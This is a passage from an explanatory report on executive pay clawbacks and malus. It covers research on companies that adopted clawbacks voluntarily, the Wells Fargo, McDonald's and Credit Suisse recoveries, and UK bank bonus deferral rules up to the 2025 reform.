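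Both proposals were pending in early December 2026. Comments on the second are due by 19 January 2027. If the SEC adopts it in 2027, companies with calendar fiscal years would first apply it in the documents they send to shareholders in 2029, according to *SEC Proposes Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris. The final version could differ, partly because two new commissioners had just been nominated. The SEC might narrow the duty to recover pay in a later rule, for example by leaving out little r restatements, but only Congress can repeal Section 954.

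## What happened at companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily

Hundreds of US companies adopted clawbacks years before Rule 10D-1 required them, and much of the evidence on how executives respond comes from these companies. After adopting clawbacks, they restated their accounts less often. They also seem to have cut research and other spending, so the clawbacks may have reduced misreporting but made underinvestment worse.

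### Who adopted, and whom to compare them with

*The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) tracked 2,183 non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large US listed companies. The number with a clawback rose from 18 in 2005 to 343 by 2009, though some of the rise may reflect a new SEC rule that made companies disclose such provisions. By 2013, about 60% of S&P 1500 companies had one, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Clawback provisions* (2016). Most of these voluntary clawbacks applied only after misconduct, which made them weaker than the later mandatory ones.

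Adopters differed from other companies in ways that could affect their accounts. Their total assets were typically almost four times as large, they were more profitable, and they had more independent directors. Some may have adopted a clawback because their accounts were already good and they wanted investors to know it. Others may have adopted one after a scandal, when they also hired a new finance chief and improved their controls. In either case, comparing restatement rates at companies with and without clawbacks would not show the clawback's effect.

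Studies usually estimate the effect of a clawback with a method called difference-in-differences. If restatements fall from 12% to 4% a year at adopters and from 10% to 7% at other companies over the same period, the estimated effect is the eight-point drop minus the three-point drop, or five percentage points. This removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share. It assumes that without the clawback, adopters would have followed the same trend as other companies.

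Matching makes that assumption more plausible. Researchers estimate each company's probability of adopting a clawback from characteristics such as its size, profitability, ownership and past restatements, then pair each adopter with the non-adopter whose probability is closest. But they can match only on what they can observe, and their data don't show, for example, whether a new finance chief is determined to improve financial reporting.

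### Fewer restatements

At the adopters, the share of yearly accounts that later needed a restatement fell from 11.9% before adoption to 1.3% after it. This raw fall exaggerates the effect because errors took about 15 months to come to light, so some of the most recent ones were still undiscovered at both adopters and non-adopters. Chan and colleagues (2012) compared the change with that at non-adopters and estimated a reduction of about eight percentage points, or six with 254 matched pairs. The conclusion held when they dropped the final year to allow more time for discovery.

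The matched comparison assigned each non-adopter a made-up adoption year, so that it too had a "before" and an "after". The coefficients imply that the odds of a restatement fell by about 68% at non-adopters after that year, and by a further 70% at adopters. Something besides clawbacks was evidently reducing restatements at companies of this kind, and the design may not have removed all of that effect.

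Before adopting clawbacks, adopters were slightly more likely than other companies to restate their accounts, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The researchers take this as evidence against the signalling explanation, because a company that wants to advertise good accounts should already have them. The difference also fits the possibility that companies adopted clawbacks after trouble, as part of a wider clean-up. Board independence, ownership and the choice of auditor changed by similar amounts in both groups, which makes a wider clean-up less likely but does not rule it out.

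deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, also found fewer restatements after adoption. Biddle, Chan and Joo (2020), in *Clawback Adoptions, Managerial Compensation Incentives, Capital Investment Mix and Efficiency*, summarize their other results. Adopters met or just beat analysts' forecasts less often than before, and their CEOs' yearly pay became more sensitive to reported profit.

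### Better accounts or fewer admissions

A restatement requires both an error and somebody who finds and admits it. Suppose 20 companies in 100 misstate their accounts and ten of those restate. If restatements drop to five, there may be half as many misstatements, or the same number with half as many admissions. Executives who could lose their bonuses have a reason to prefer fewer admissions. The economist Diane Denis raised this objection in 2012, and added that auditors might check a company less carefully if it has a clawback.

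Auditors' behavior after adoption is consistent with either explanation. Their fees fell by about 6.5% relative to fees at non-adopters, they finished about a day and a half sooner, and they reported fewer serious weaknesses in companies' internal controls. Chan and her co-authors infer that there was less risk to check, but an auditor who relaxed because of the clawback would produce the same changes.

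After companies adopted clawbacks, investors reacted more strongly to their profit announcements. When profit beat the forecast by an amount equal to 1% of the share price, the price rose by 0.8 percentage points more than before adoption. Investors evidently trusted the figures more, but they may have been responding to the clawback itself rather than to any improvement in the accounts.

Measures that do not depend on anyone admitting an error are more useful here. One is accruals, the entries that make profit differ from cash flow, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for or an allowance for bad debts. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from its sales growth and equipment, and treat the rest as discretionary. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that profit-raising discretionary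 accruals fell by 2% of assets after adoption, relative to matched companies. Together with the drop in narrow beats, this suggests that executives manipulated the books less, although the fall in restatements probably overstates the improvement.

Executives also seldom saw a clawback enforced, so experience gave them little reason to hide errors. A 2017 working paper by Ilona Babenko and others identified 242 companies that had adopted a clawback and later restated their accounts. Only three disclosed that they had used it, according to Strategic Finance's *Clawback provisions for executive compensation*. One was the clothing company Warnaco, which cut the bonuses of its CEO, its finance chief and a division president after a restatement in 2006. Many of the other restatements may have involved no misconduct, so the clawback might not have applied. But if executives expected boards to do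 nothing, they had little reason either to conceal errors or to stop making them. Chan and her co-authors argued in 2012 that the sums at stake may be small, but that the added damage to an executive's reputation could still make a clawback a substantial penalty.

### From the books to the business

Executives can raise profit by cutting research, advertising or maintenance, which accounting researchers call real earnings management. This cannot trigger a clawback because the accounts are still accurate and don't need to be restated.

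Chan and colleagues tested whether executives switched methods by matching companies twice, which left 236 pairs that were statistically alike on all twelve characteristics compared. The table shows the changes after adoption relative to the matched companies, in percentage points of assets. Each measure is the difference between a company's actual figure and the figure predicted from its sales and industry.

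| Measure | Change after adoption | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals that raise profit | −2.0 | 0.019 |
| Research, advertising and overhead spending | −2.4 | 0.023 |
| Cash flow from operations | −1.4 | 0.025 |
| Production costs | +0.1 | 0.841 |
| All earnings management combined | +2.6 | 0.064 |

For a company with $1 billion of assets, the second row is equivalent to about $24 million less spending a year. The lower cash flow may come from discounts and easy credit that pull sales forward. The combined figure rose, but the rise was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how the CEO was paid, so the safer conclusion is that earnings management did not fall overall. By their count, 58% of adopters shifted from accounting methods of managing earnings to real ones, compared with 30% of the matched companies.

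An invented example shows why a clawback could have this effect. A finance chief will earn a $600,000 bonus if profit reaches its target, and the company is $5 million short. He could delay writing off some bad debts, with a 30% chance of a restatement that would do $300,000 of damage to his career, so his expected cost is $90,000. Or he could cut $5 million of research, which would eventually cost him $200,000 through the shares he keeps. Without a clawback, he delays the write-offs. A clawback that the board always enforced would add 30% of $600,000, or $180,000, to the expected cost of delaying them, raising it to $270,000. He would then cut the research instead and still collect his bonus. Delaying the write-offs would only have moved profit from one year to another, but the research may be lost for good.

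A second effect comes from investors' greater trust. If they put more weight on reported profit, cutting a project to increase that profit raises today's share price more. In the example from the start of the report, a CEO gained from a cut if he was about to sell more than 75% of his shares. If the immediate gain rises from $1 to $1.20 a share, that threshold drops to about 71%. Chan and her co-authors take this argument from a 2005 model by Ralf Ewert and Alfred Wagenhofer, in which stricter accounting standards make real earnings management more rewarding. So a clawback can lengthen an executive's incentive horizon for accurate accounts while giving him more reason to sacrifice long-term investment for today's share price.

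The switch was large at fast-growing companies and at those with many short-term institutional investors, where missing a target does the most harm. At other companies it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern fits the myopia explanation better than the idea that clawbacks prompted a general search for waste.

Adopters that increased real earnings management had a return on assets 1.9 percentage points higher in the year of adoption, relative to other companies, but lost 1.8 points over the next three years. Part of the initial rise is nearly automatic, because low spending raises profit and was one of the criteria used to identify these companies. The later decline is more informative, because profit should have stayed higher if the cuts had removed waste. Either the companies resumed the spending, as they seem to do after CEOs' vesting dates, or the lost projects had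 begun to reduce revenue.

### Machines in place of research

A company can raise this year's profit by cutting research, without investing less overall. Under US accounting rules, it generally must deduct research spending from profit at once, but it can spread the cost of a machine over the machine's life. If it drops a $10 million research project and buys a $10 million machine that will last ten years, this year's profit is $9 million higher and total investment is unchanged.

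Biddle and colleagues looked for this swap around 136 voluntary adoptions between 2005 and 2012, again comparing adopters with matched companies. Research spending fell and capital spending rose at companies whose executives received more of their yearly pay in bonuses and equity grants. These companies also became more likely to spend less on research than their opportunities seemed to justify. The effect disappeared when the researchers dated each clawback two or three years early, which makes a trend already under way a less likely explanation.

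Biddle, Chan and Joo had expected executives with large holdings of shares and options to resist shifting money from research to capital spending, because such executives should care about long-run value. Instead, research fell and capital spending rose at companies where those holdings mattered more to the CEO. This is less surprising if a CEO's incentives depend on how soon he will sell, which the size of his holdings does not show. In the published version of their paper (2023), they report that the effects were stronger at companies prone to misreporting. Executives there had presumably relied more on accounting methods to manage earnings, and so had more to replace.

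Restatements correct only the official accounts, so executives may also have turned to figures outside them. A 2019 study by Kyung, Lee and Marquardt, cited by Biddle and his co-authors, found that adopters more often published poor-quality "non-GAAP" earnings, which are profit figures that leave out costs the company chooses.

### Caution as another explanation

Research spending may have fallen for a different reason. In *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) argue that many events that trigger clawbacks tend to follow risky policies and erratic results, so managers who want to keep their pay will run a steadier company. They found that after companies adopted clawbacks, their share prices became less volatile and they invested and borrowed more conservatively. The results held in ordinary regressions, in a matched sample and with instrumental variables.

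Capital spending should help distinguish the two explanations. An executive who wants higher profit this year can shift spending from research to equipment, but one who wants less risk has reason to cut both. An earlier draft of the Babenko paper reported lower spending on both, but Biddle and his co-authors found that capital spending rose and that the volatility of company performance did not change significantly. Biddle's team criticized that draft for lacking a matched sample, which the published version has. The motive could differ between companies, depending on whether executives worry more about this year's target or a future scandal.

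It is also unclear whether more caution is bad for shareholders. In a draft of their paper, Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2019) concluded that the reduction in risk appeared to benefit them. Banks also seemed to favour it. Chan, Chen and Chen (2013), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on bank loan contracting*, found that banks charged adopters lower interest rates and lent to them for longer, although these companies had cut research. But a lender gains little from a successful research programme and can lose its money if the company takes too much risk, so the better loan terms are weak evidence of how the cuts affected shareholders.

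### When a clawback costs more than it is worth

Executives who may lose part of their pay will want something in return. *The Relative Efficiency of Clawback Provisions in Compensation Contracts* (Levine and Smith, 2010) models when a company should accept that cost. A manager chooses whether to work hard on a project. An early report indicates, imperfectly, whether the project is good, and later the project either brings in cash or does not. Without a clawback, the company pays a bonus as soon as the report is good, whereas with one it holds the bonus back and cancels some or all of it if the cash doesn't arrive. Strictly, this second arrangement is deferral with malus, since the manager never has to return money.

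The manager gives later pay a weight d between 0 and 1. The weight is low if he is impatient, close to retirement or likely to leave for another job and forfeit the bonus. He is also averse to risk, which Levine and Smith represent by valuing a payment at its square root. Hard work becomes worth his while when

d × √bonus × (extra chance of earning it through hard work) = his cost of effort.

The bonus therefore has to grow with 1/d². If d is 0.9, it must be 23% larger than for a perfectly patient manager.

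A hypothetical example shows when a clawback stops being worthwhile. Suppose hard work raises the chance of a good project from 40% to 80%. A good project always produces a good report and has a 90% chance of bringing in cash. A bad one produces a good report a quarter of the time and never brings in cash. Suppose also that a bonus paid immediately has to be $1 million. A manager who works hard has an 85% chance of a good report, so the bonus has an expected cost of $850,000. Under a clawback that cancels the whole bonus if no cash arrives, he has a 72% chance of being paid.

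| Weight on later pay (d) | Bonus needed with the clawback | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $694,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.9 | $857,000 | $617,000 |
| 0.8 | $1,085,000 | $781,000 |
| 0.7 | $1,417,000 | $1,020,000 |

The clawback is cheaper when the manager is patient, because the cash is better evidence of hard work than the early report. Once d falls below about 0.77, the company does better to pay at once, even though it will sometimes reward failure. The example assumes that the manager cannot inflate the early report. If he can, the clawback becomes more attractive, because a bad project will never bring in the cash, however good its report looked. Levine and Smith also found that a clawback always does at least as well as restricted shares. Restricted shares pay nothing if the cash doesn't arrive, but a clawback contract can still release part of the bonus when bad luck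 may be to blame.

Most voluntary clawbacks let executives receive their bonuses immediately, so impatience does little to reduce what the bonuses are worth to them. But they dislike the risk of having to return the money, perhaps because of somebody else's mistake. In the model in *The Costs and Benefits of Clawback Provisions in CEO Compensation* (Chen, Greene and Owers, 2015), a clawback lengthens the horizon of incentives and curbs misreporting, but it can also tie pay less reliably to effort, which leads managers to work less hard and lowers the company's value.

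Companies may therefore raise pay to compensate executives for the risk of a clawback, but the evidence that they do is thin. Biddle and colleagues found that the amount by which pay exceeded its expected level did not change significantly after adoption. This may be because clawbacks are rarely enforced. If one company in ten restates its accounts each year, and one restatement in 80 leads to recovery, a CEO has a 1-in-800 chance of losing a bonus. On a $1 million bonus, the expected loss is $1,250, which is hardly worth negotiating over. A clawback that boards had to enforce could have a larger effect on pay.

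Boards may instead have changed what they pay for. Dunshee's *Clawbacks* (2018) cites a study by Kroos, Schabus and Verbeeten, which found that the link between finance chiefs' bonuses and return on assets nearly doubled in strength after adoption. The increase was smaller at companies where misreporting was easier, according to the American Accounting Association. Dunshee concludes that the worry about executives resisting restatements is overstated. The finding supports that conclusion only weakly, because it shows that boards trusted the figures more, but not that the figures had become more reliable. An executive whose bonus depends more on profit also has more to gain from cutting research. Biddle and his co-authors, however, found no significant change in the link between pay and profit in their sample.

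The strength of the clawback also seems to matter. Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018) compared strong provisions with weak ones, judging strength by what companies disclosed to shareholders. According to Biddle et al.'s summary, strong provisions improved reporting more, and performance-based CEO pay rose less at companies that had them. One possible reason is that executives who face a real threat of recovery ask for less of their pay in a form the company can reclaim. Comparing adopters with one another avoids some of the differences between adopters and non-adopters, but boards also choose how strict to be, and a board that writes a tough clawback is probably tougher in other ways.

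### Companies that had no choice

Rule 10D-1 could provide a better test because it forced clawbacks on companies that had not chosen to adopt them, but large companies are of little use for this test. *Clawback Policies Beyond Compliance* (2024), by the pay consultancy FW Cook, calls the December 2023 deadline "something of a non-event" for them because many already had provisions that met or exceeded the new standard. In the consultancy's survey, 80% of large companies had clawbacks that went further than the SEC required. The companies that the rule changed are therefore mostly smaller ones, and comparing them with the large early adopters would bring back the original selection problem.

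A fairer comparison would match small companies that adopted a clawback in 2023 with similar small companies that already had a strong policy. The effects could be weaker or stronger than those of voluntary adoption. A compulsory clawback sends no signal about the quality of a company's accounts, and Chan and colleagues (2012) warn that boards may enforce a clawback less vigorously if they didn't choose it. But the mandatory version applies even without misconduct and leaves boards little discretion, so executives have more reason to take it seriously. If executives respond by raising profit through business decisions instead of accounting, research spending should fall most at the newly covered companies whose bonuses depend most on profit.

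## Pay revoked in practice at Wells Fargo, McDonald's and Credit Suisse

Companies rarely disclose using a clawback, so most of the detail about how revocation works comes from a few large cases. The US bank Wells Fargo cancelled and reclaimed executives' pay after a sales scandal. McDonald's sued its former CEO to recover money it had agreed to let him keep. The Swiss government ordered cuts to deferred bonuses at Credit Suisse after a state-backed rescue. None of these revocations depended on a restatement, so the US rules on mandatory recovery did not apply.

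### Twelve years from warning to forfeiture at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo set its branch staff high targets for selling accounts and cards, and many met them by cheating. They may have opened up to 2 million unauthorized accounts, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo* (2016). On 8 September 2016 the bank announced settlements with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney. Seventeen days later its independent directors took pay away from the CEO, John Stumpf, and from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business since 2007.

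The directors also hired a law firm to investigate. Their findings, in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), go back to 2002, when almost an entire Colorado branch cheated on a sales promotion. In August 2004 an internal investigator warned that employees "feel they cannot make sales goals without gaming the system" and feared losing their jobs if they missed the goals. The investigator recommended reducing or dropping the goals. The warning reached the chief auditor and a senior lawyer, among others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed it higher, and a memorandum to Tolstedt that December did not mention it.

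| Date | Event | Time until the directors acted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2002 | Investigators uncover the cheating in Colorado | 14 years |
| August 2004 | An internal report blames the sales goals | 12 years |
| October 2013 | The *Los Angeles Times* reports on sales practices | 3 years |
| February 2014 | Management tells the board that sales practices are a significant risk | 2 years 7 months |
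| 8 September 2016 | The bank announces the settlements | 17 days |

The earliest cuts to managers' incentive pay recorded in the report were made in February 2016, eleven and a half years after the 2004 warning. They ranged from 1% to 3% and applied to managers below the top executive committee. Stumpf and Tolstedt lost no pay until September, by which time the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations since 2011.

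Even UK rules, which allow clawback for seven to ten years, would not have reached back to 2004. But most of the delay came after someone inside the bank had found the problem. The directors, describing their own conduct, write that nobody presented it to them as a noteworthy risk before 2014. However, the board's audit committee papers had mentioned sales "gaming" since at least 2002, though usually in a list with embezzlement and other staff misconduct.

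From 2014 the board committee that set executives' pay considered the problem every February. Management advised against cutting pay for 2013 because it was already working on the problem. A year later the chief risk officer considered the decision a "close call" but again recommended no cut. In 2016 several directors on the committee challenged Stumpf's view that all his senior executives, including Tolstedt, should be treated similarly. He persisted, and they accepted his recommendation.

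Most directors then believed that about 230 employees had lost their jobs, mainly in Southern California. Internal investigators had counted 1,229 departures over sales practices in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft presentation for directors in May 2015 had included a fuller figure, but it was removed before the meeting, most likely because Tolstedt's risk officer, with her support, called it unreliable. The committee that could cut Tolstedt's pay therefore relied partly on her for information.

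### What the Wells Fargo board took

The board acted against the two executives in September 2016 and again on 7 April 2017. The amounts below come from a press release by Wells Fargo (2017), and they differ slightly from the totals when added up because of rounding.

| Pay | Stumpf | Tolstedt |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested share awards, cancelled in September 2016 | $41 million | $19 million |
| Vested options she had not exercised, cancelled in April 2017 | None | $47 million |
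| Shares already delivered, reclaimed in April 2017 | $28 million | None |
| Total | $69 million | $67 million |

Only the $28 million, about a fifth of the total, was strictly clawback. Stumpf had received those shares in March 2016 under a March 2013 grant, according to a later Wells Fargo court document.

Tolstedt's options fall between malus and clawback. They had vested, but she had not yet exercised them, so the bank did not have to recover any shares or cash from her. The board threatened to dismiss her for cause unless she promised in writing, by 27 September, not to exercise any options until the investigation ended. She agreed, and also accepted that the board could then decide how many she would lose. In April the board confirmed that there had been cause to dismiss her and cancelled the options.

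Stumpf consented to the first forfeiture, so the bank got most of the money from both executives without having to win a lawsuit. The board also dismissed four senior managers and cut the pay of eight current executives by about $32 million, bringing the total to more than $180 million.

This penalty was unusually severe. Fortune (2016) noted that a few years earlier, scandals at large banks had not forced any CEO to return a bonus. *The Wells Fargo Clawback* (Romanek, 2016) reports that the board did more than its own clawback policy required. Critics in the U.S. Senate (2016) still wrote to the board that the September forfeiture was only a fraction of Stumpf's total pay.

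### Whether the threat had deterred anyone

Stumpf and Tolstedt had more than $100 million between them in unvested awards and unexercised options, all of it at risk if the scandal came out, yet neither gave up the sales model. The threat of losing pay over hidden damage has little effect on executives who don't think there is any, and Stumpf seems not to have believed that he was taking a serious risk. He blamed a few bad employees, and managers across the bank thought until well into 2015 that the practices did customers no harm.

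He and Tolstedt also had little reason to expect the penalty. The pay committee had considered the sales practices three times without cutting their pay. In terms of the earlier model, F (the amount at stake) was very large, but p (the chance that the company would discover the harm and act) probably looked close to zero.

An executive can also lower p by withholding information from the board, and the more he stands to forfeit, the more reason he has to do it. The directors found that Tolstedt and her risk officer had withheld dismissal figures, but thought the two probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms. On her lawyers' advice, Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and there is no direct evidence that she was protecting her pay.

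The quality of new accounts suggests that other pressures mattered more. The share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It began to recover in 2013, as the bank eased its sales goals, and passed 95% by 2016. Most of the improvement therefore came before any top executive had lost any pay. Fear of forfeiting pay may have contributed after the newspaper articles, but so would fear of regulators and further bad publicity.

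This scandal shows that a great deal of deferred pay is not enough by itself to prevent misconduct. One case can't show how well forfeiture deters in general, because no one writes a report when an executive drops a bad sales target for fear of losing deferred shares.

### The exit terms at McDonald's

McDonald's dismissed its CEO, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee that consisted of messages and video calls. He told the company's outside lawyers he had had no other relationships with employees. The board treated the dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep severance pay and share awards he would otherwise have forfeited. The package was worth around $40 million by outside estimates.

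An anonymous tip in July 2020 led McDonald's to investigate its former chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, again. The company said it found evidence of sexual relationships with three other employees in his last year, including photographs he sent from his work e-mail account. He had also approved a share grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to one of the women. On 10 August McDonald's sued him in the Delaware Court of Chancery, arguing that he had obtained his exit terms by lying.

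Easterbrook replied that the e-mails had been on McDonald's own servers when the company negotiated those terms. This was awkward for the board, whose first inquiry had missed the e-mails, but the judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2021. In a settlement that December, Easterbrook apologized and returned cash and share awards then worth more than $105 million. McDonald's shares had risen by about a third since his dismissal, which helps explain why the sum was so much larger than the early estimates.

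If the board had found cause in 2019, Easterbrook's awards would have lapsed and he would have had to sue to get them. Because it didn't, McDonald's had to sue to undo an agreement it had signed. Its claim depended on his having misled the inquiry. If he had admitted everything and the board had still offered the same terms, the company would have had much weaker grounds for recovering the money, even though his underlying conduct would have been the same.

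Wells Fargo's board avoided this problem by freezing Tolstedt's options for six months and deciding on cause after it had investigated. McDonald's decided within weeks. A quick agreement fixes the executive's pay when the board knows least about what he did, though it also avoids a public fight, which is valuable to a company that needs to install a new CEO.

In January 2023 the SEC fined Easterbrook $400,000 and barred him for five years from serving as an officer or director of a public company. It also found that McDonald's should have told investors that the board had used its discretion in treating his dismissal as without cause. The SEC did not fine the company, partly because it had recovered the pay from him.

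### Credit Suisse's bonuses in the Swiss courts

UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse on 19 March 2023, after clients had lost confidence in the bank and the Swiss state had provided support. Article 10a of the Swiss Banking Act provides for limits on variable pay at a major bank that takes state aid. On 23 May, the Federal Department of Finance told Credit Suisse to cancel all outstanding bonuses for its executive board, half for the management level below and a quarter for the level below that. These three groups included about 1,000 people.

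Swissinfo reported that the executive board had already waived its variable pay, so the order probably cost its members little. The order also did not apply to bonuses the bank had already paid. According to Blick's *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen*, these came to 32 billion francs in the ten years before the collapse, during which the bank lost 3.2 billion francs overall.

Twelve managers from below the executive board appealed together and won on 31 March 2025. In its press release, *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court explained that the unpaid bonuses were contractual claims, which the Swiss constitution protects as property, so a permanent cut needed a clear legal basis. Article 10a allows measures "for the duration" of state support. The court took this to permit only a temporary stop on payment, and the support had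 ended by 11 August 2023. The judges added that neither the finance department nor UBS had shown that any of the twelve had endangered the bank through wrongdoing.

The department and UBS appealed. In July 2025 the Federal Supreme Court let them withhold the money until it had decided the case (finews.asia, *Bonus Dispute*), and on 16 September 2026 it ruled in their favour. It read the disputed phrase as a limit on when the government may impose a measure, not on how long the measure lasts; the government had also told parliament, when explaining the law, that measures could go as far as cancellation (cash.ch, *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*). In the court's view, a mere delay would have let the managers benefit from state aid later (Bloomberg, *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*).

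The Supreme Court agreed that personal fault was irrelevant but drew the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that Article 10a is meant to prevent rather than punish, so the government did not have to prove that anyone had done wrong. The court also thought the cuts were reasonable. They averaged 68,000 francs, while the managers' cash pay in their last year, which was not cut, averaged about 1.4 million.

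The cut is about 5% of a year's cash pay, so it is easy to defend as fair, but it probably deters little. A manager two levels below the executive board can do little to keep a large bank from needing a rescue, and he would lose only a quarter of his outstanding bonus if the bank needed one.

The ruling is final, and four similar appeals in the lower court were on hold until it was issued. Managers may still have claims against the bank under their employment contracts, which civil courts or arbitrators would decide. Those claims now look considerably weaker because the Supreme Court has upheld the order the bank was obeying.

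A separate dispute concerns Contingent Capital Awards, a form of pay that was supposed to shrink automatically. Some senior Credit Suisse staff held these awards, whose value followed that of the bank's AT1 bonds, a risky kind of debt. When the Swiss financial regulator ordered the bonds written off in the rescue, Credit Suisse asked it to confirm that the order did not cover the awards, according to finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*. A lower court has since revoked the write-off, and UBS is appealing.

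### Why it is easier to keep money than to get it back

| | Wells Fargo | McDonald's | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The independent directors | The board, by suing and then settling | The Swiss finance department |
| Trigger | A sales scandal, after public settlements | Evidence that the CEO had misled the exit inquiry | State support for the bank |
| Delay | 12 years after the 2004 warning | 8 months from dismissal to discovery, 17 more to settlement | 2 months after the rescue |
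| Unpaid or paid | About four fifths undelivered | Severance and share awards he had been allowed to keep | Unpaid only |
| Resistance | Little, and mostly settled by agreement | A lawsuit lasting 16 months | An appeal that managers won in 2025 and lost in 2026 |

Under malus the executive has to sue, while under clawback the company does. This matters even when both sides have equally strong cases. Suppose a company and a former executive dispute a $3 million award, each has an even chance of winning, and a lawsuit would cost each of them $2 million. Suing would bring in $1.5 million on average, less than it costs, so neither side would sue. The full $3 million would therefore stay with whoever already holds it, which is the company under malus and the executive under clawback.

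The twelve Credit Suisse managers had an average of 68,000 francs each at stake, hardly enough to justify separate cases, and they sued jointly. UBS kept the money throughout the litigation, including the eighteen months after the managers had won in the lower court. McDonald's, by contrast, had to recover pay that Easterbrook already held, although his share awards were easier to recover than cash he might have spent.

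Malus still carries legal risk. The Swiss managers nearly won because their bonuses were already contractual rights, but the Supreme Court gave some weight to warnings in their pay plans that the bank might cancel awards. A company relying on malus needs to put such warnings in writing before it makes the award.

### Why boards hold back

A board that cancels pay for misconduct publicly admits that it failed to supervise someone, and shareholders can use that admission against it. The committee of Wells Fargo directors that investigated the executives was at the same time considering shareholders' demands for lawsuits over the scandal. Directors who quietly let awards vest avoid the embarrassment of that admission and the awkwardness of pursuing a colleague.

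A CEO's support for his team makes this harder, as Stumpf's did in February 2016. Seven months later the board, with the same powers, cancelled $19 million of Tolstedt's awards and refused her a bonus. By then both the directors and the public had learned that the dismissals ran to thousands, so it is impossible to tell how far the directors changed their minds because of better information and how far because of public pressure. Boards with neither new information nor public pressure may well behave as this one did in February. Governments lack a board's personal ties to the executives, and the Swiss government acted within two months, but it had just put public money at risk and the law required it to act.

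## Bank bonus deferral and malus rules since 2009

Bank regulators can make sure that bankers have unvested pay to cancel, though they can't easily make a reluctant board cancel a colleague's pay. After the financial crisis, the UK and the EU required banks to defer bonuses because a bad bet may look profitable until after the banker has collected his bonus. The UK went furthest, making senior managers wait up to seven years, but in October 2025 it cut the minimum wait to four. US agencies have been trying to write a comparable rule since 2011.

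### Why regulators wanted bonuses to wait

The reasoning comes from the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The Forum, a group of national financial authorities, became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in the month it published the principles. The document compares two employees who earn their bank the same short-run profit. One is a trader who closes every position by the evening. The other arranges long-term loans that bring in large fees at once but may default years later. Many banks would have paid them similar bonuses.

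A bank can deal with this by charging for risk when it sets the bonus, or by making the payment depend on how the risk turns out. The Forum wanted banks to do both. Risk measures are imperfect, and employees paid according to them have a reason to take risks the measures miss. Paying for outcomes often fails to penalize bets that rarely lose but lose a great deal when they do. Suppose a position has a 5% chance of a large loss each year. The chance of no such loss in four years is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the banker will probably collect the whole bonus even if the bet was bad.

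The Forum suggested holding part or all of a bonus in something like an escrow account and cancelling it if the bank, or the positions the employee took on, did badly. The Forum called this clawback, but this report calls it malus. Ordinary vesting would not have the same effect, because an employee usually forfeits unvested shares only by leaving. A bad loan therefore costs him money only if it lowers the share price or gets him dismissed. A chief executive may worry about the share price, but most employees below that level think their own work hardly affects it.

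Market participants doubted that banks would change unless all of them did, since a bank that was alone in deferring bonuses could lose staff to its rivals. Deferral can also fail when a new employer replaces the unvested bonus that a banker forfeits by leaving, because he then has nothing at stake in the loans he left behind.

In September 2009, the FSB (2009) set numerical standards for applying the principles. It said banks should defer 40% to 60% of the bonuses of senior executives and other important risk takers, and more than 60% for the most senior. Deferral should last at least three years, with the pay vesting no faster than in equal annual instalments. Banks should also cancel unvested pay if the firm or the employee's business line does badly.

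### The UK's rules grow longer

The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank regulator, put these standards into its Remuneration Code in 2010. The code covered material risk takers, employees whose decisions could materially affect the bank's risk. Banks generally had to defer at least 40% of these employees' bonuses for three years or more, and 60% of bonuses of £500,000 or above.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took over the supervision of banks in 2013, went well beyond the FSB's minimum. It required bonuses awarded from January 2015 to be subject to clawback for seven years after the award. In 2016 it extended this to ten years for senior managers if an investigation was still open after seven. It also lengthened deferral to seven years for senior managers, with nothing vesting before the third year, and to five years for some other staff in senior or supervisory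 roles. "Senior managers" here means only people whose appointments need regulatory approval, such as the chief executive, finance chief and chief risk officer.

Since 2017, the PRA has generally required a bank that replaces a recruit's forfeited bonus to make the replacement subject to malus and clawback if the former employer finds that the recruit was at fault.

### What changed in October 2025

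In the PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025), the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority set a single minimum deferral period of four years for all material risk takers whose bonuses the deferral rules cover. They had first proposed five years for senior managers, but shortened this to four after a consultation that drew twenty responses. Deferred pay can now start to vest after one year. In a news release, the PRA (2025) describes the change as a cut from eight years to four, because some managers previously had to hold their shares for up to a year after the seven-year deferral period.

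Suppose a senior manager receives a £1 million bonus. Under the old rules, his bank had to defer 60% of it, or £600,000, which could vest in five parts of £120,000 in years 3 to 7. The bank now has to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the remaining £340,000:

0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £340,000 = £264,000 + £204,000 = £468,000.

This can vest in four parts of £117,000. The table shows how much the bank could still cancel just after each part vests.

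| Time since the award | Unvested under the old rules | Unvested under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| At the award | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Year 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| Year 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| Year 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| Year 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| Year 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| Year 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| Year 7 | £0 | £0 |

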